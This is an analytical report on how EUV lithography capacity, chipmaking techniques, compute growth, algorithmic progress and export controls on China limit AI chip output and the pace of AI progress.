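Chipmakers can also get more output from the EUV machines they already own. ASML (2026) says that many of its upgrades are mostly software, so customers get the extra output immediately, with little downtime. A hypothetical 5% speedup across 300 machines would add as much capacity as 15 new machines without taking up more space in the fab, which is especially useful while TSMC is short of clean rooms. The fab's other equipment still has to keep up, or wafers that leave the EUV machine sooner may just wait longer for etching.

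Faster machines could raise Patel's ceiling by more than the extra machines would. Suppose the 275 machines installed before 2026 keep to his rate of 591,300 passes a year, and each later machine averages 115 wafers an hour, day and night. That is half the rated speed of 230, and ASML's 2018 planning rule implied the same fraction. The later machines would then make about 1 million passes a year each. Patel's 700 machines could print about 295 gigawatts of chips a year instead of 200, and 791 machines could print about 340.

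Patel and colleagues report that the dose of light a layer needs rises steeply as its features shrink, so finer features could offset some of this gain. They also warned in 2023 that sources above 600 watts might wear out mirrors and masks too quickly. ASML's demonstration shows that a 1,000-watt source can work, but only long use in a fab will show how long the mirrors and masks last.

### High-NA machines

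A High-NA machine can print some patterns in one pass that a standard machine has to split over two or three. ASML says its customers have reported replacing three masks with one, and about 100 process steps with 10. So a High-NA machine can do the work of more than one standard machine, even though it is slower than the standard machine's 230 wafers an hour. The table shows how many standard machines it replaces at its rated speed of 175 wafers an hour and at the 135 it had reportedly reached by September 2026.

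| Standard passes replaced by one High-NA pass | At 175 wafers an hour | At 135 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Intel's current use of High-NA machines belongs mostly in the first row, because standard machines can print the same layers. Intel bought High-NA machines for development and now also uses them to make products. According to ASML, Intel says this has increased its output. By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on its High-NA machines.

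ASML once planned to make 20 High-NA machines a year by 2028, a target that Patel and colleagues considered impossible. If it did, and each High-NA pass replaced two standard ones, the 20 machines would add as much capacity as 23 to 30 standard machines. But most of them would make chips other than today's AI accelerators. Samsung plans to start volume production with High-NA in 2028, beginning with DRAM, and Intel plans to use it for its next major process the same year. TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI processors, doesn't plan to use High-NA in production until 2030 or 2031.

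TSMC's main objection to High-NA machines is the price, about $400 million each, or twice that of a standard machine. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023 that two standard passes would cost less than one High-NA pass until about 2030. When a pattern is split in two, each half has features spaced farther apart and needs much less light, so the standard machine can run at full speed. The High-NA machine has to print the whole pattern at a high dose of light, which slows it down. Patel and colleagues also noticed that ASML promised lower costs in its 2020 presentations but only a simpler process from 2021.

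Fouquet answered this objection in July, saying that High-NA will become cheaper than the alternatives once the machine matures, as happened with earlier generations. Judging by its timetable, TSMC expects this to take several more years.

A shortage changes the cost comparison, which assumes that a chipmaker can buy as many standard machines as it wants. If both types are available, a High-NA machine that costs twice as much as a standard one and does the work of 1.5 is a poor purchase. If ASML has no standard machines left to sell, buying a High-NA machine still lets the chipmaker make more chips.

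### Multi-patterning and pattern shaping

Multi-patterning splits one layer over several rounds of printing. In a common form called litho-etch-litho-etch, the fab prints every second line of the pattern and etches those lines into a protective film. It then coats the wafer with new resist, prints the lines in between and etches again. The finished lines are closer together than the machine could print in a single round.

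Two rounds of EUV patterning don't quite halve the minimum spacing from one line to the next, because the second set of lines is never placed perfectly. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) puts the limit at about 32 nm for one round and 21 to 23 nm for two. The second round also roughly doubles the layer's lithography cost and requires repeating dozens of steps on other machines.

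The same method lets DUV machines do some of the work of EUV machines. TSMC's first 7 nm process used no EUV at all, and Chinese chipmakers rely on the method because they can't buy EUV machines. Using it at 3 nm would be much harder. If each of the 20 EUV layers took three or four DUV passes, a wafer would need 110 to 130 rounds of lithography instead of 70. At a day to a day and a half per round, the wafer would spend 16 to 28 weeks in the fab instead of 10 to 15. Every extra round could also add defects, and the finest features might not be printable at all.

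DRAM is more promising because it has fewer EUV layers to replace. As late as 2023, Patel and colleagues considered Micron's DRAM the densest in the world, though Micron was still making it with DUV. Samsung had lost its lead partly because it adopted EUV too early.

Suppose memory makers replaced one EUV layer with three DUV passes on each of the 170,000 DRAM wafers needed for a gigawatt of AI compute. They would save 170,000 EUV passes, or 0.29 of a machine at Patel's rate, but need 510,000 more DUV passes. ASML's next immersion machine should process 330 wafers an hour. If it ran at half that speed, it would complete about 1.4 million passes a year, so the extra passes would need 0.35 of a DUV machine. Chipmakers would need slightly more than one DUV machine for each EUV machine they saved, plus more etching and deposition equipment.

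DUV machines are too scarce to make that exchange attractive. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans the same 30% increases for them as for EUV. Its October warning covered both types. Fouquet said in July that DRAM makers were moving in the opposite direction, replacing multi-patterning with single EUV passes because it costs less. They would probably return to DUV only if they couldn't get EUV machines.

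Pattern shaping is another technique meant to avoid the second EUV pass. In 2023 Applied Materials introduced Sculpta, a machine that fires a ribbon of plasma at the wafer at an angle. The plasma stretches the printed features in one direction and hardly changes their width. A fab can therefore print short lines with wide gaps between their ends, then lengthen the lines until the gaps shrink to the desired size. Gaps that small would normally require a second mask.

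Applied Materials claimed that using its machine to replace one double-patterned layer would save $250 million in equipment for a fab making 100,000 wafers a month, plus $50 per wafer in running costs. Patel and colleagues estimated that the machine could eventually cut spending on EUV by up to $4.5 billion a year. At their price of $170 million per EUV machine, that would buy about 26 EUV machines a year, more than half the number ASML shipped in 2025.

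Pattern shaping can't pack more lines side by side, so it helps only with certain layers. If it removed three of the 20 EUV passes from each 3 nm wafer (three is an illustrative number), a gigawatt of Rubin chips would need 8% fewer passes in total. Demand for EUV machines has still grown since 2023. Pattern shaping may have slowed that growth, but it hasn't prevented the shortage.

### Older 7 nm fabs

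Fabs could also make AI chips on older processes that need little or no EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Dylan Patel in March, argued for this by comparing Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, with the much newer B100. In 16-bit calculations, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second and the B100 a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of this threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could reuse on the older process.

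He guessed that the world can make about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm wafers, around 150,000 a month, and that the chips from each 7 nm wafer would do about half as much work. By his own inputs, a year's output would be 1.8 million 7 nm wafers, equal to 900,000 at 3 nm. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, their chips would do the work of about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips, though they would use more electricity. That is much less than the 50 or 100 gigawatts he thought this capacity might add.

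Dylan Patel replied that the older chips would lose far more than half their performance, because large AI models don't run on a single chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, spread one model over 160 GPUs. The chips constantly exchange partial results, and the data slows down each time it has to travel further:

- Within a chip, it moves at tens of terabytes a second or more.
- Between GPUs in the same rack, it moves at about one terabyte a second.
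- Between racks, it moves at about a tenth of a terabyte a second.

A 7 nm chip has fewer transistors, so the same model needs more chips and sends more of its data over the slower connections between them, and the processors spend more time waiting. As evidence, he compared two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell should be two or three times as fast based on calculating speed, but he says the difference is about twentyfold when each runs DeepSeek's model at 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

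This is good evidence that calculating speed is a poor guide to performance, but weak evidence against using older fabs. Dylan Patel says that TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on the same generation of process, so the twentyfold gain must have come from design, networking and software. For example, Blackwell systems link 72 GPUs closely together, while most Hopper systems link eight. Patel agrees that a new 7 nm chip could copy some of these improvements but not others, and he doesn't estimate how much performance would be left.

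The comparison also depends on the task. Producing 100 tokens a second for each user requires fast connections between chips. Slow connections would matter much less for a small model that fits on one or two chips, or for work that can wait until the next day.

Memory is a more serious obstacle. Each 7 nm accelerator would still need HBM, which is already scarce and is itself made with EUV. In the count for Rubin, memory takes about 820,000 of the 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt, so moving the processors to 7 nm would save at most about 60% of those passes. AI companies would also have to outbid the other customers of the 7 nm lines.

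Older fabs could therefore add about 7%, or 16 gigawatts, to a ceiling of 226 gigawatts if Dwarkesh Patel's guess of half the work per wafer is right. If data movement cuts the work to a quarter, they would add 3 to 4%, or about 8 gigawatts. Either amount is large compared with the 20 or so gigawatts that the United States is adding in 2026. Dylan Patel accepts that companies might use older fabs this way if computing becomes valuable enough, but he thinks it unlikely.

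Larger packages would reduce the penalty for using older chips, because data moves much faster between dies in the same package than between separate packages, though more slowly than within a die. Nvidia puts two large dies in each Blackwell and Rubin package and plans four for Rubin Ultra. Huawei has also put two dies in one package to get more from its 7 nm process.

Tesla's Dojo went furthest, joining 25 chips in a package the size of a whole wafer. It had no room for HBM, and Dylan Patel says it was excellent for an older kind of image-recognition model but poor for the transformers behind today's language models. Larger packages are also harder to cool and to supply with data. They make 7 nm chips more useful but don't help those chips catch up with 3 nm chips, which can be packaged the same way.

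## What limited chip output means for the pace of AI

If chip production grows more slowly, AI will probably advance more slowly too, but not immediately. New chips add to an existing stock, leading developers can obtain chips that would otherwise go to other users, and better algorithms let developers do more with each chip. It is hardest to predict whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without many more chips.

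### From chips to capability

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It grew about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia began recording Rubin sales.

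Developers use all working chips, including those sold in earlier quarters. The chips' combined computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. This implies that about 13 million were sold in 2025. The table is based on the assumptions that sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and that no chips are retired.

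| Yearly sales after 2026 | Stock at end of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 53 million | 137 million | 345 million |
| Grow 1.7-fold a year | 53 million | 110 million | 206 million |
| Stay flat | 53 million | 87 million | 120 million |

Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would more than double in two years.

The leading AI developers use less than half of this stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 38% of the roughly 16 million that were probably running by then. Some of the estimates are very rough, and DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

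Each developer divides its chips between training models, running experiments and serving users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development and the other half to serve users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce the released models, and the rest to experiments. If the proportion was the same in 2025, final runs took about 5% of OpenAI's computing power. The company could therefore train a much larger model without any new chips, but it would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users.

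More training compute generally produces a more capable model. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's stock of AI compute has grown only 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to its *AI chip production*. The largest training runs have therefore been using a growing share of the world's chips, and that can't continue indefinitely.

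### Three sources of new computing power

The computing power that chipmakers add each year is

AI's share of wafers × total wafers × performance per wafer.

AI accelerators took about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. If their share rose to 100%, new computing power would grow about ninefold (1 ÷ 0.11), or just over three doublings. At the present rate of one doubling every nine months, that is less than two and a half years of growth. After that, growth would depend on making more wafers and getting more performance from each.

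AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that chip efficiency would rise 1.35-fold a year. ASML plans to deliver enough EUV machines to increase the total in use by about a quarter each year until 2028. If total wafer output grew at the same rate, the computing power produced would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.35 × 1.25).

To keep new computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's share of wafers would then have to rise by about half each year. It would pass 50% in 2029 and reach 100% in 2031. After that, new computing power would double every 16 months instead of every nine.

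AI's share will stay below 100%, because phones, PCs and cars need chips too. A rise to 50% would provide just over two doublings. The easy gains may run out before 2031, since AI is already taking over most of TSMC's 3 nm production. But faster EUV machines could raise the number of wafers by more than a quarter a year.

Computing power also understates some improvements. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Each unit of computing power could support almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

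Other companies' AI chips are a second temporary source of growth for leading developers. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, growing faster than the world's total. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

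Their growth would then have to slow to the world's rate unless the whole industry expanded faster. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from around $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Developers would also need fabs to make the chips.

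These growth rates lead to very different totals within a few years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If it grew 1.7-fold a year for five years, they would use only about 14 times as much.

### How far better algorithms can replace chips

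Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If it triples in a year, they can match last year's model with a third of the compute. Estimates of how fast it improves vary widely. The highest come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines benchmark scores with training compute and release dates.

| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers |
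|---|---|---|
| Studies cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models |
| | 2.5-fold | Initial training, frontier models |
| | 3-fold | Initial training, all models |
| | 3.5-fold and 10-fold | The whole training process |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | A 2024 study |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | The most capable models |
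| | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | Models with the most efficient algorithms |

Growth in effective compute is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 1.7-fold a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute before | After | Doublings a year, compared with before |
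|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 46% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 5.1-fold | 60% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 17-fold | 72% |

With algorithms improving threefold a year, AI progress would continue at 60% of its former pace. Algorithms would have to improve almost ninefold a year to restore that pace.

Algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate with fewer new chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with training compute, and at the level common in 2023 it accounts for a 352-fold gain. Researchers limited to small computers would have seen much less of this gain. Because so much of the progress came from one change, the average yearly rate is also a poor guide to the next few years.

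*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier came mostly from more training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. Private techniques also helped, and some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result.

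Better algorithms made much more difference below the frontier, where they cut the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability by a factor of up to 8,000. A chip shortage may therefore delay new capabilities more than it slows the fall in compute needed for existing ones.

### Whether automated AI research would stall for lack of chips

AI systems might eventually do the research that improves their own algorithms. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. Some people expect this loop to cause a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. Sceptics reply that researchers also need chips to run large tests of their ideas.

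Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement as an equation:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, both human and AI. F combines K and L into total research effort. The exponent φ shows whether past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. θ is a constant.

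The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters most. This parameter of F measures how well labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for missing chips, and an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which earlier researchers consider possible. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help.

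They estimated σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 and tried two versions of the model:

- **Raw computing power.** As the price of computing fell, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, so labour and computing power are good substitutes.
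- **Frontier experiments.** This version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each one became more expensive as models grew. The result is σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

Random error is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since the standard errors are at most 0.66 and 0.42. Which version is more realistic depends on the experiments researchers need. The raw-computing version is more realistic if small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, and the frontier version is more realistic if important ideas have to be tested near full size.

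The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu took the 2024 ratio between OpenAI's research and training compute from one press report and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued that a lack of chips probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, at least at first. Better researchers can design more informative experiments and learn more from small ones. Algorithms also kept improving even as larger models made near-full-size experiments much more expensive. Economists usually estimate σ from modest changes in ordinary industries, which may reveal little about the effects of a huge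 increase in research labour.

Davidson also points out that a large acceleration is possible even if labour and computing power complement each other. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, if the two start out equally important and the supply of AI researchers becomes unlimited while chips stay fixed, research effort can rise by at most a factor of 0.5^(σ/(σ − 1)).

| σ | Maximum increase in research effort |
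|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

A σ of 0.9 would rule out an endless explosion but still allow decades of research at today's pace to happen in months. At 0.2, a lack of chips would prevent almost all acceleration. Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error includes 0.5.

The transformer's history supports the sceptics. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a small experiment would have understated its value. AI researchers limited to small tests might reject similar ideas, though they could learn to predict which advantages grow with scale.

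Cunningham and colleagues ask whether improvements in AI speed up research enough to make progress accelerate even if human labour and training compute stay fixed. In their calibration, this happens if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, which is too low, but they think it has been rising.

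The 9% figure is a rough estimate based on how much faster engineers reportedly work with AI. It could fall if AI takes over the easy parts of research and leaves experiments as the limit on progress. Any acceleration may also be brief. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, however good AI researchers become.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. A chip shortage would weaken this loop directly, because some of the extra revenue would go to higher prices instead of more chips.

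AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an October 2026 finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. Doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase, so this growth can't last long. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their computing power such work now takes.

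Newer theory hasn't resolved the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human researchers, but deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Better evidence would have to come from AI companies, especially data on how their spending on experiments has changed and how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

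### Higher rents and longer contracts

The price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips normally lose value as faster ones appear. Patel describes how the rent for an H100 might have fallen from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, as Blackwell and then Rubin became plentiful. Patel thinks the rent rose because buyers can't get enough new chips, so it depends on what an H100 can earn. An H100 can earn more than it did three years ago because today's models do more valuable work and cost less to run.

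Rents rose further during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for Blackwell's B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent. The H200 has the same kind of processor as the H100 but much more memory, so its larger increase may reflect the memory shortage. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

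Some of these sources have an interest in a strong market. SemiAnalysis helps customers find GPUs to rent, and the figures in the Nvidia article came through the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But Epoch AI also reported a rise of about 30% by May, so the direction seems clear. Besides the lack of processors, another cause was that server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in memory costs, which led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new data centres.

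Cloud companies can now demand longer commitments. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to a blog post by the investor Tunguz (2026). SemiAnalysis says AI labs sign contracts for four or five years, often for 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs at a time. The labs also renew contracts for older chips, which keeps those chips off the market. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

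OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with this risk differently. Patel says OpenAI signed huge contracts early, some with companies that had never built a data centre. Anthropic committed to less because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew more slowly than expected. But its annualized revenue jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it suddenly needed far more chips.

Anthropic then agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of another, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) for up to $15 billion a year. If all of that money were for the first data centre, the rent would be about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The true rate is lower because the money also covers part of the second, but it is probably still well above the rate in an early long-term contract. Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have five or six gigawatts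 by the end of 2026, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Anthropic's caution may therefore have raised its spending more than it reduced its computing power. A university or start-up that can't pay such prices has to use fewer chips.

### Forecasts of slower progress after 2027

Some forecasts of a slowdown depend more on diminishing returns from using more computing power than on chip factories. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in February 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026. He thought larger models and a wave of new chips would still bring gains that year, but he doubted that two newer methods could sustain progress for long. One is reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. The other is letting models reason for longer, which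 becomes very expensive.

Chip shortages make Ord's concern about cost more serious. A developer pays for a larger training run once, but longer reasoning uses extra computing power every time someone asks a question. Shortages may also limit how far labs can expand reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, labs including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding it at the then-current rate for only one or two years before running short of computing power.

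*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, which together would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. Recently, training compute has grown fivefold a year, which with the same progress in algorithms gives a tenfold increase about every ten months. The reply's own figures therefore imply progress at roughly half the recent pace, which Ord could reasonably call appreciable slowing.

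*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes less help from better algorithms. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, such as half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The paper assumes that this horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power, and it uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to estimate how long a slowdown in computing power growth would delay AI progress. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability, because more of the progress needed to reach them would have to happen after the slowdown begins.

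Under this rule, a fall from fivefold to 1.7-fold growth in computing power would cut the pace of progress to a third, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every twelve. If algorithms instead kept improving threefold a year regardless of chip supply, the pace would fall only to 60% of its previous rate. Neither calculation includes a large acceleration from automated AI research, which could offset the slowdown if small experiments are enough.

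## Export controls on chipmaking tools and China's attempt to replace them

No EUV machine has reached a customer in China, because the Dutch government won't let ASML ship one. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make nearly all of the most advanced chipmaking tools, and since 2019 the three governments have restricted a growing list of them. The controls have kept China's output of AI chips small and its best manufacturing process about five years behind TSMC's. But Chinese fabs have bought hundreds of DUV machines, and Chinese companies are now trying to build their own machines.

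### Why governments control tools as well as chips

Blocking the sale of one EUV machine can deprive a Chinese company of far more GPUs than blocking the sale of a single GPU. By Patel's figures, 3.4 machines working for a year can do the EUV printing for a gigawatt of chips, or about 400,000 Rubin GPUs. One machine could therefore do the printing for about 118,000 GPUs a year, or nearly 1.2 million over ten years. This is an upper limit, because the buyer would also need the rest of the fab and the skill to run it.

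Tools are also much harder to smuggle than chips. A few GPUs fit in a suitcase, but ASML's most advanced EUV machines weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), and need ASML's engineers to assemble them.

The disadvantage of tool controls is that they work slowly. Machines already in China keep making chips, and a chipmaker that expects a ban can buy extra machines before the ban starts.

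### How American rules apply to Dutch and Japanese machines

The American government can directly require licences for exports by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, it relies on rules that apply to American parts and technology abroad. A foreign-made product needs an American licence if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China. The government can lower that threshold for particular products, even to zero.

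The Foreign Direct Product Rule can require a licence for a product made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the product contains no American parts. The United States used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

ASML would find it hard to defy such a rule because it makes its EUV light source in San Diego and another part of the machine in Connecticut. But American officials have usually tried to persuade allies first. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* recounts that ASML's first EUV machine for China contained too little American content for the United States to block it, so American officials showed an intelligence assessment to the Dutch government, which let the export licence lapse.

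A separate American rule covers people. American citizens, residents and companies need permission to support China's advanced fabs, so American toolmakers can't service their machines there. ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

### The controls since 2019

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse |
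| October 2022 | United States | Required licences for tools going to Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, or advanced memory; restricted Americans from helping those fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Extended its rules to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they go to advanced fabs |
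| End of 2023 | Netherlands | Partly revoked ASML's licence to ship its two newest DUV models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Took over the licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Added 24 types of tool, HBM and about 140 companies; applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Added more measuring and inspection equipment |
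| September 2025 | United States | Extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year in November |

The American rules of December 2024 exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands because both countries had their own controls. The United States hasn't substantially updated its rules on tools since then, according to ChinaTalk.

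The Dutch refusal to allow EUV exports to China had the clearest effect, because ASML had no competitor and China had no EUV machines already. Controls on DUV machines came later and were looser. Shilov, in *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*, explains that ASML's newest DUV models can make 7 nm and even 5 nm-class chips, but most of its Chinese customers make older kinds of chips. So the rules let older fabs keep buying many DUV machines. Supporters of tighter controls say Chinese companies buy tools for an older fab and then move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

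Chinese chipmakers used the opportunity to buy more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. By that estimate, more than half of the machines arrived after the Dutch controls on DUV began.

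### The MATCH Act

Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) in April 2026 to close these gaps. It was not yet law in early December, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law unless the White House has it removed.

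The bill has two main parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. One would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, which would end the distinction between older and advanced fabs. The other would restrict sales of tools, spare parts and servicing to five Chinese companies and all their affiliates:

- SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest foundry
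- Hua Hong, another foundry
- Huawei
- CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), which makes DRAM
- YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), which makes flash storage

A House committee removed a third restriction, on machines that etch wafers at very low temperatures.

American officials would first have to ask the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate version of the bill allows 150 days for these talks, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the talks failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself. If Trump signed the bill in late December, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or as late as late August if extended.

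The rules on servicing have changed the most. According to Eastland, the final text lets ASML and others service restricted machines if they get American permission. An earlier version would have banned this servicing. The effect depends on which licences the Commerce Department grants. The Senate version, as Zhang describes it, already used licences but told officials to deny them, which is in effect a ban. Without such an instruction, officials could allow repairs at a fab that makes car chips and refuse them at SMIC's 7 nm lines.

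The Dutch government calls the bill's reach into other countries unacceptable, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and the European Commission wants Congress to drop it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Amuse on X, a newsletter that supports Trump's approach, also opposes the bill, arguing that a fixed standard would leave the president with little to offer allies for their cooperation. ChinaTalk notes that a law would also prevent future presidents from relaxing existing controls on their own. That is an advantage if presidents might otherwise trade the controls away.

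### What SMIC and Huawei can make without EUV

SMIC makes 7 nm chips by multi-patterning with DUV machines. The extra rounds of patterning add time, cost and defects. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%. At half the yield, SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. In February 2025, the Financial Times had already reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's Ascend 910C, up from about 20% a year earlier. If both figures are right, yields have hardly improved since.

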